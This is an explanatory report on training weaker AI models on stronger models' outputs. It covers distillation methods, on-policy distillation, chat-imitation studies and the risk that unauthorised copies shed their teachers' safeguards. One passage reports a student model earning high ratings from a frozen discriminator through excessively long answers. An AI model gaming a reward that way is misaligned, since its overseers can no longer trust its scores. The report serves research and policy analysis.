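# Training on the outputs of stronger AI models: how far it copies their abilities, in chat and in programming

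## What it means to imitate a model

Model imitation is the training of one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. A company or researcher sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions, saves the replies, and trains the weaker model, called the student, on the resulting question-and-answer pairs. The procedure is usually called distillation, which the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined in testimony before the US Senate as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different one. It requires no break-in, because the imitator can question the teacher as any other customer does.

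### What a developer sells and what it keeps

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

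Fine-tuning is further training on data that developers choose for a purpose. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning can have a large effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) started with GPT models that solved almost none of a set of short Python problems. After further training on public code, the largest solved 28.8%. This fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens, so the term does not always mean a small amount of training.

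Most companies with strong models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, a paid interface that takes in text and returns text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that customers can ask anything they like but cannot see the model's training data, architecture or probabilities for the next word. Many recent models also write out a long reasoning trace before the final answer, and companies usually obscure the full trace, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. A model that outsiders can query but not download is called proprietary. For an imitator who cannot afford pretraining, the natural starting point is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The imitator then fine-tunes it on the proprietary model's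 answers.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

The technique began with researchers who owned both models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large, slow network into a small one that needed less computation. Their networks sorted inputs such as images into classes by giving every class a probability, including the wrong ones. Given a picture of a BMW, a network might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain information about how the large network generalises, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out. So they trained the small network to match the whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

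Very small probabilities barely influence training, so Hinton and colleagues first flattened the distribution. A network computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(z/T), where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together, which gives the small ones more influence. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network (the teacher) made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network (the student) made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the examples used to train the student, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave that class on images of other digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the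 test after the researchers corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, although they tuned this correction on the test itself.

An imitator working through an API usually doesn't see the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the teacher gives Tuesday 60%, Wednesday 30% and everything else the remaining 10%. If the teacher then writes "Tuesday", the imitator sees only that word and can't tell from this one example that Wednesday was also likely, as someone with access to the probabilities could.

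Let p(w) be the teacher's probability for the next word w, and q(w) the student's. Distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimize −Σ p(w) log q(w) at each position, summed over all possible words. Training on text alone minimizes −log q(w) for the single word that the teacher wrote. If the teacher picks its words in proportion to p, the second quantity equals the first on average. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the same information, and the imitator compensates for the noise by training on more text.

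"Distillation" once usually meant training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that the term now also covers training on pairs of prompts and outputs, and even using a strong model to judge a weaker one's attempts. In this broad sense, distillation is any training of a student on a teacher's outputs, whether or not the teacher's owner agrees. The term "imitation model" is narrower and refers to a student whose makers have neither the teacher's weights nor its training data.

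Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the owner's terms of access, though the line is less clear in practice than in a contract. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, writes in the Interconnects essay *The distillation panic* that training on the outputs of closed APIs has always been a grey area. His own institute distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models.

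### From model extraction to ChatGPT

Security researchers have studied imitation as a kind of theft. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked services that let customers train a simple model and charge others for its predictions. One common type, logistic regression, takes d numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. The weights and the constant make d + 1 unknowns. The probability returned by each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are normally enough to solve for the entire model. The researchers extracted an exact equivalent of one model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Extraction still worked when only labels were returned, but it took up to a hundred times as many queries.

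Equation-solving copies a model in the full sense, but it does not scale to a model with billions of weights, and later imitators settled for similar behaviour. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the translations. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between a translation and a human reference. From English to German, Bing scored 32.9 and its imitation 32.4, and no imitation scored more than 0.6 below its original. They estimated that the data cost as little as $10. In trials where they also trained the original model, an imitation with a different architecture did nearly as well, and using queries from a different domain of text slowed the copying but did not prevent it.

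Gudibande and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, found that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers had copied its style far better than its abilities. Several groups had trained such models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the makers of one, Vicuna, put it at 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. By the spring of 2023, many people in the technology business believed that open models had nearly caught up and that the leading companies would soon have no advantage left. The Berkeley group disputed that belief within months. All the models in that debate are now long obsolete.

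Translation had been a poor guide to imitating ChatGPT. Wallace and his co-authors trained their student models from scratch, and a translation company's main secret was its training data, which its system's outputs largely revealed. ChatGPT depended on secret fine-tuning data and also on a secret base model stronger than any that outsiders could download. A file of ChatGPT's answers is a fair substitute for the fine-tuning data, but it is much less obvious that it can substitute for the base model.

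### One skill or all of them

Much confusion about whether imitation works comes from not specifying what the imitator wants to copy. Local imitation copies a teacher model on one kind of task, such as judging whether a tweet is friendly or hostile, while broad imitation copies it across all its tasks and behaviours. Broad imitation is harder because the imitator needs examples of nearly everything the teacher does, and the student model must then behave like the teacher on many requests that the examples didn't cover.

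The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to prompt for and in what volume. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took this approach in an early study of programming, *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*. They tried to train a much smaller model to copy individual abilities of a commercial model, such as translating code between programming languages, rather than to reproduce the whole model.

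### Measuring a copy

A student's score on a test means little by itself, since a good base model may have scored nearly as well before it saw a single answer from the teacher. A more useful figure is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (student's score − base model's score) / (teacher's score − base model's score)

If the base model scores 20, the teacher scores 60, and the student, which is the base model after training on the teacher's answers, scores 40, then the student has gained 20 of a possible 40 points and closed 50% of the gap. The same calculation works for the digit experiment above, using errors instead of scores. The small network went from 146 errors to 74, and the teacher made 67, so the network closed 72 of the 79-error gap, or 91%. Researchers who study the reverse case, a strong model trained on a weaker one's labels, call a ratio of the same form "performance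 gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and co-authors.

This measure can mislead. It is negative if training makes the student worse, and it exceeds 100% if the student outscores the teacher. It is also unstable when the base and teacher have similar scores. If the base scores 58 and the teacher 60, a one-point gain by chance counts as closing half the gap. Nor does the measure show that the teacher was necessary, because answers written by people or a cheaper model might have closed as much of the gap. Testing this requires training on those answers and comparing the results.

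Scores are also easier to trust for programs than for essays, because running a program shows whether it works, while judging an essay takes a reader, who can mistake polish for knowledge. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, HumanEval, to test programs by running them. It consists of 164 handwritten problems, each a short description of a Python function together with unit tests, which run the function on an input and compare the result with the right one. If the task is to add one to every number in a list, the input [1, 2, 3] must give [2, 3, 4]. A program that does this passes whether it uses a loop or a single line. Comparing its text with a reference solution would penalise one of these two versions even though both are correct, and the researchers found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

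The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Testers often sample many attempts per problem to get a steadier estimate. If c of n attempts pass every test, the problem scores c/n (50 passes out of 200 give 0.25), and pass@1 is the average over all problems. Pass@k allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. For each problem it is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the chance that all k fail. The score can depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and 70.2% when allowed a hundred.

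A program can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. HumanEval has fewer than eight tests per problem on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), a stricter set of tests for the same problems lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%.

### Why cheap copying would matter

Imitation could add to catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer builds a model that can help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, but trains it to refuse such requests and watches for misuse. If others can copy the ability cheaply from the model's answers, they get it without those safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their makers release the weights. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same argument to programming, where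 a student model may acquire strong coding skills but little, if any, of its teacher's safety training.

On this view, a lead is as fragile as a safeguard. A developer well ahead of its rivals has time to spend some months on testing, or to slow down. If rivals can train on its outputs, the lead starts to shrink as soon as the model goes on sale, and the developer can be sure of keeping it only by not selling the model. The same applies to countries. The United States limits chip exports to China to preserve a national lead, and wider use of distillation could undercut those limits, as Reuters reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap matters less than the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down, and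 that distillation deserves particular attention for that reason.

All of this depends on how much ability distillation transfers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published on distillation as a safety issue, but they sell the models that others copy and so have a commercial reason to warn about it. Sokhansanj objects that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes to the strongest copies, as opposed to small models that pose little danger. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo that favours government action, concedes that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. The reported campaigns of 2024 to 2026 show that companies want to copy stronger models, but not that copying gives them most of those models' abilities.

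Programming is a good test of how far imitation copies a model's abilities. It is among the abilities that imitators most want, it is directly useful for cyberattacks, and it can be scored more reliably than conversation because the code can be run. Li and colleagues had built imitation models for code by 2023, but that alone doesn't show how close such models come to their teachers, or whether a student that can copy a ten-line function can also copy the solution to a contest problem or a repair to a large codebase.

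## How a student is trained on a teacher's outputs

Imitators usually choose prompts, collect the teacher's answers, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. *SODA* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative, still treats this method as the default when a proprietary teacher returns only text.

### Choosing the prompts

The easiest prompts to get are questions that someone has already collected. To train models that imitate ChatGPT, Gudibande and colleagues used a public corpus of about 24,000 questions and 27,000 ChatGPT answers. Question banks in mathematics and programming often include solutions or tests, so the imitator can check the teacher's answers.

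Conversations that users have shared are closer to what people actually ask. The same group took about 90,000 ChatGPT dialogues from ShareGPT, a website where users posted them, which gave the group prompts and answers without querying ChatGPT. Removing duplicate queries and non-English conversations left about 50,000. The prompts in their combined collection were varied, with an average BLEU overlap of 8% between a query and the one most like it, compared with 61% in an academic set of similar size.

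If no suitable pool of examples exists, a model can write one. This method is called Self-Instruct, after a 2022 paper by Wang and co-authors. The imitator writes a few seed examples, shows some of them to a model, asks for new ones of the same kind, and repeats. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten question-answer pairs about facts on Wikipedia. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five random pairs and asked for similar but distinct ones, until they had 6,000 more. The new examples stay close to the seeds, so the method suits local imitation better than broad imitation.

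### Collecting and filtering the answers

Imitators sometimes collect several answers to each prompt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed projects that tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released without its training data. The projects' fine-tuning sets ranged from 817 to 1.4 million examples.

Filtering usually removes duplicates, easy questions and wrong answers. One project, Light-R1, started with a million mathematics problems and had a small model attempt them all. It selected the roughly 76,000 that the small model usually failed, collected R1's solutions to those, and kept only the correct ones. To check correctness, a project can compare a mathematical result with the known one, run a program against tests, and have another language model judge most other answers.

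The choice of checker strongly affects how many examples are kept. Another project in the survey, Bespoke-Stratos, kept 25% of its examples when fixed rules checked the mathematics and 73% when GPT-4o-mini did. Either the rules rejected many correct answers because of their format, or GPT-4o-mini accepted many wrong ones.

Filtering also lets the student train on outputs that are better than the teacher's average. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the imitator can tell which ones, the training set can include only the correct solutions.

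### The loss

For fine-tuning, the imitator joins each prompt and its answer into one text, with markers to show where each begins. The student reads this text and, at every position in the answer, assigns a probability to the token that the teacher wrote there. The loss is

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's answer. The student sees the prompt, but its tokens add nothing to the loss, since the aim is to answer as the teacher does and not to write questions as users do.

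Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the teacher's answer is "It is Canberra", treated here as three tokens. The student gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "Canberra" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, for a total of 3.22. Each training step pushes up the correct token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, here 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so the push is strongest for "Canberra". If the probabilities later reach 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the total loss falls to 1.31.

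Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the loss is also −log of the probability of the whole answer (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, and −log 0.04 = 3.22). Fine-tuning therefore makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's whole answers.

### Why the student spreads its probability

A teacher can usually answer in more than one way. The student's average loss at each position is −Σ p(w) log q(w), where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that this loss differs from the forward KL divergence, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), a standard measure of mismatch, only by a term that the student can't affect. Both are lowest when q equals p.

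A student much smaller than its teacher may not be able to reach that point, and then the formula determines which errors it makes. −log q(w) rises without limit as q(w) approaches zero, so training penalizes the student heavily for ruling out anything the teacher sometimes writes, and much less for giving some probability to things the teacher almost never writes.

Suppose a teacher answers a programming task with a correct loop 49.5% of the time, a correct built-in function 49.5% of the time, and buggy code 1% of the time. Suppose also that a crude student can learn only one of two behaviours. It can give each option a third of the time, or it can give the loop 98% of the time and the others 1% each. The average loss is 1.10 for the first behaviour and 2.34 for the second, so fine-tuning selects the first. The student then writes buggy code a third of the time, though it would have done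 so only 1% of the time with the second behaviour.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a small simulation. The teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 had several peaks, while the student's could have only one. After fine-tuning on samples from the teacher, the student spread its probability across all ten numbers.

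### How errors accumulate

The main weakness of this training is that the student practises on the teacher's text but must later continue its own. In the example above, the student learned to write "Canberra" after the teacher's words "It is". When the student answers alone, every token it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. If it misreads a problem in the second line of a solution, it has made a mistake that a good teacher seldom makes, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover.

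Robotics researchers had analysed this problem long before chatbots. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the learner departs from the expert at a step, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. If no single step can cost more than 1, then

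learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

Roughly, there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps, which gives a bound of T²ε bad steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 bad steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With 200 steps, the bound is 40.

This is a worst case, in which the learner never recovers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that such cases exist, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and retrains the learner on all the data so far. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with an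 added loss of at most u, the learner's extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now measured in the learner's own situations. This bound grows in proportion to the length T rather than to its square.

Later theory was more favourable to ordinary imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed the logarithmic loss used for language models. It assumed that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same weights at every step, and that the score for a whole task has a fixed maximum R, as when a solution passes or fails. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall after n demonstrations is of order R log|Π| / n, regardless of the task's length, where |Π| is the number of candidate behaviours that training chooses among. Because this loss measures the probability of complete answers, a low value limits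 how far whole answers can drift from the expert's. Under these assumptions, consulting the expert during training brings no general improvement. The quadratic dependence on task length can return if the expert acts partly at random and the maximum score grows with length.

In practice, DAgger-like methods often beat ordinary fine-tuning, so some assumption must fail. It may be the assumption that the student can represent the teacher, which is doubtful when a small model copies a large one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that without this assumption, errors grow with length again. Even if the best possible student differs only slightly from the teacher, training can produce one whose difference is that amount multiplied by the number of tokens. But they also proved that this factor affects every loss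 that adds up token by token, including those used with DAgger-like methods, so it is a poor explanation of why those methods do better.

When a teacher makes random errors, consulting it about the student's own attempts can work better than training the student on the teacher's recorded answers. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* by Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), the teacher has some chance of slipping at each step, and the student should match what the teacher would do without slips. If a teacher slips on 1% of steps, only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-step answers contains no slip. The researchers proved that the number of recorded answers a student needs can grow exponentially with the length of the answers, and that consulting the teacher about the student's own attempts avoids this growth. Most of the proofs assume that the student's makers know what the noise looks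 like, which they normally don't. Still, an experiment on school mathematics problems agreed with the theory. A version of the consulting method did about as well as fine-tuning on recorded answers when the teacher was clean, and much better when it was noisy.

### On-policy distillation

Applied to language models, the DAgger idea is called on-policy distillation ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of acting). Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define it as training with a teacher's guidance on text that the student generates. The student writes an answer. The teacher then reads it, without writing anything, and computes how probable it would have found each token. In the most common version, every token gets a reward of

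log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

and reinforcement learning makes tokens with high rewards more likely. If the student wrote a word to which it gave 60% and the teacher 1%, the reward is −4.09. If the teacher gave it 90%, the reward is +0.41.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only feedback would have been that the answer was wrong.

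On average, this training minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which weights each mismatch by how often the student writes the token. In the example of the loop and the bug, the student that gives each option a probability of one third now has the higher divergence, 0.91 against 0.63, so training pushes the student towards nearly always writing the loop.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same property makes the method fragile, using a student with several teachers. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text averages their probabilities, while on-policy distillation in effect multiplies them. Suppose one teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and another gives it 50%. Averaging gives about 75%, while multiplying (taking the geometric mean and rescaling) gives 91%, which preserves more of the first teacher's confidence.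 But if the first teacher gives the correct answer 90% and the second is badly wrong and gives it 0.1%, averaging gives 45% and multiplying gives 9%. This can matter even with a single teacher, because developers often keep the student close to the original model, which then acts as a second teacher.

A high score does not make a model a good teacher either. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had been improved by reinforcement learning, then distilled a larger, slightly higher-scoring model from the same family into it. The student fell back to roughly its level before the reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost the same effect. They concluded that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and know something the student has not learned.

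On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, which an API usually doesn't provide. It is also awkward when the student and teacher divide text into different tokens. It therefore suits developers who distil their own models or open-weight ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it.

### The teacher as grader and as writer of tasks

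A teacher that returns only text can still judge the student's attempts. In the simplest setup, it scores each attempt, and the score is the reward in reinforcement learning. Chi and colleagues instead trained a separate model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator rated highly. The discriminator has to keep learning, because when they froze it, the student began earning high ratings with excessively long answers after about 300 steps.

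A single score doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher compare several of its own answers with the student's attempts and write a list of weighted criteria. The teacher then checked each attempt against each criterion without seeing the reference answers, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the attempt met. On one problem, which had no solution, a partly correct attempt scored 0.77 on the criteria, and one with an invented derivation and a guessed answer scored 0.23. A judge that gave each attempt a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55.

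The teacher can also supply the tasks and leave the solving to the student. An imitator might use the Self-Instruct method to generate programming problems and tests, have the student attempt the problems, and reward the programs that pass. The student never sees the teacher's solutions, so it can find different ones, but faulty programs that pass faulty tests are rewarded too. Hong and colleagues note that the student learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The same is true of tasks that are too easy or too hard for the student.

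### How much the newer methods gain

Most of the measurements come from contest mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen3 technical report, in which a student fine-tuned on teacher text solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. Further training of that student with reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

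In its own version, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60%, then used on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts to bring it to 70%. The company extrapolated from the trend to estimate that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as the on-policy stage. Because the on-policy run started from the fine-tuned model, the result is evidence for using both methods in sequence.

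Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, asked whether the student must keep producing new attempts during training. They collected one set of the student's attempts before training, had the teacher score them once, and reused them throughout. This method beat full on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and ran up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair, the student averaged 9.0% on four mathematics contests before training, and the teacher averaged 47.5%. Full on-policy distillation raised the student's average to 26.2%, closing 45% of the gap, while reusing the attempts raised it to 39.8%, closing 80%.

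The advantage of reusing saved attempts was largest when the two models initially assigned very different probabilities to tokens. In such pairs, the student's new attempts grew longer during training and drifted into text that the teacher scored unreliably. When the models' probabilities were already similar, generating new attempts throughout training worked as well or slightly better. When the researchers replaced the student's saved attempts with the teacher's answers in two pairs, keeping everything else the same, both students did worse. The saved attempts must also be reasonably good, and those from a base model were too weak.

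That test has fewer confounds than most. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of fine-tuning with on-policy distillation changes two things at once. Fine-tuning uses the teacher's text, and typically only its correct solutions, while on-policy distillation uses the student's text and passes on all of the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes.

An imitator of a proprietary model is more interested in methods that need only text. Hong and colleagues compared three methods with the same open-weight teacher, the same student and about 17,000 mathematics problems:

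| Method | Needs from the teacher | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | – | 15.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | text | 17.3% | 4% |
| On-policy distillation | probabilities | 32.8% | 42% |
| Grading by criteria | text | 45.9% | 74% |
| Teacher | – | 56.5% | – |

The 4% probably understates what fine-tuning can do, since Thinking Machines Lab used over twenty times as many prompts. Grading also takes more work from the teacher, which wrote four answers to each problem, drew up the criteria and checked eight attempts. Even so, a student can evidently learn a lot without the teacher's probabilities. The same method raised the student's score on one contest from 7.1% to 41.7% when the teacher was GPT-5.2, which was reached only through its API.

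The gains in general chat were much smaller. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 user prompts and had GPT-4o score the students trained on them. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. On a set of prompts from a different source, fine-tuning lowered its score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training with the discriminator raised it to 50.4. People who compared answers also preferred the students trained with the discriminator. But GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on the first set, less than the student trained with the discriminator. A model this small is unlikely to have overtaken its teacher in general ability, so GPT-4o's scores probably measured something narrower.

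## What imitation copied in general chat

The high scores that GPT-4o gave a small student model continue a pattern that began with the first copies of ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, several groups built chatbots for a few hundred dollars each that people and AI judges liked almost as much as the teacher model. On tests of knowledge, however, these chatbots did much worse than the teacher.

### The claims of early 2023

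*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model with 7 billion weights, to imitate text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same period as ChatGPT. Starting from 175 examples written by people, text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 instructions and answers by the Self-Instruct method. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The five student authors then compared the two models' answers to everyday requests, such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

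There were only 179 comparisons, so the true preference for Alpaca could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The group warned that the evaluation was limited and that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974.

LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, for around $300. *Vicuna* (2023) claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality but described its own evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 wrote most of the 80 test questions, which covered eight categories, and graded each answer out of 10. Vicuna's grades totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

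That percentage doesn't account for the base model's score. LLaMA 13B scored 513, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, before any training on ChatGPT's answers. On these figures, Vicuna closed 69% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. But GPT-4 graded answers in pairs, and Vicuna's total was 694 when its answers were paired with LLaMA's. Using that total, Vicuna closed slightly more than 100% of the gap. The grades evidently depended on which answers GPT-4 was comparing, so they can't support a precise claim about quality.

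Members of the same group soon studied the method more carefully. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict which answer people will like, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments, compared with 3 of 20 when the researchers gave it a reference solution.

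The paper's opening example contains an error of this kind. Asked how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated itself, while Vicuna gave three tidy examples. One was that the purchases might push up mortgage rates, but buying bonds normally pushes interest rates down. GPT-4 nevertheless called Vicuna's answer accurate and preferred it.

### High ratings, flat test scores

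Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT to find out what explained such ratings. They started from three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and trained them on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. For broad imitation, they combined the ShareGPT dialogues and the public question corpus with 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers where people talked to ChatGPT. For local imitation, they used the 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated.

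About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The majority of three ratings decided each comparison. The researchers left out prompts that closely resembled the training data. They also left out prompts about code, because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers.

The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Since ties count, two equally good models would get this result if workers called 40% of the comparisons a tie. Judging by the ratings alone, the student therefore seemed roughly as good as ChatGPT. The ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added imitation data, but they kept improving with larger base models. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, though it chose ChatGPT's answers somewhat more often than the workers did.

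The group then ran three tests with known answers. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, Natural Questions covers facts found in Wikipedia, and HumanEval is the set of short Python problems described earlier. Training on the broad data improved none of these scores, and adding more data barely changed them or lowered them. Using a larger base model raised all three.

The HumanEval result matters most for programming. About 16% of a small sample of ShareGPT requests concerned code, so the students were trained on some programs written by ChatGPT, but they did not get better at programming. The favourable human ratings do not contradict this, because the workers never saw a coding prompt. Students trained mainly on code did improve, so the result applies to training on a broad mixture of chat, not to imitation of code in general.

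### What the students did copy

The students had learned to write like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers compared each student's answer with one ChatGPT answer and used a second ChatGPT answer as the practical ceiling. Treating that ceiling as the teacher's score gives the share of the gap closed on each feature of style:

| Feature | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share of the gap closed |
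|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Tone was the easiest to copy. It had reached 99% after 20 million tokens, when the students matched only half of ChatGPT's lists.

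One of the paper's examples shows why this combination misled people. The prompt asked how "actor-critic" algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the student both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a conclusion. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic. A reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell which answer is more accurate without checking them, which takes far longer than reading them.

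### Broad data and targeted data

Local imitation worked much better. The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added a second task, summarising news articles. Its targeted data were ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from a different source. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

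| Model and training data | Natural Questions | Share of the gap closed | News summaries | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 17 | – | 22.1 | – |
| 7B, broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| 7B, targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| 13B, none | 20 | – | 27.3 | – |
| 13B, broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| 13B, targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | 39.9 | – |

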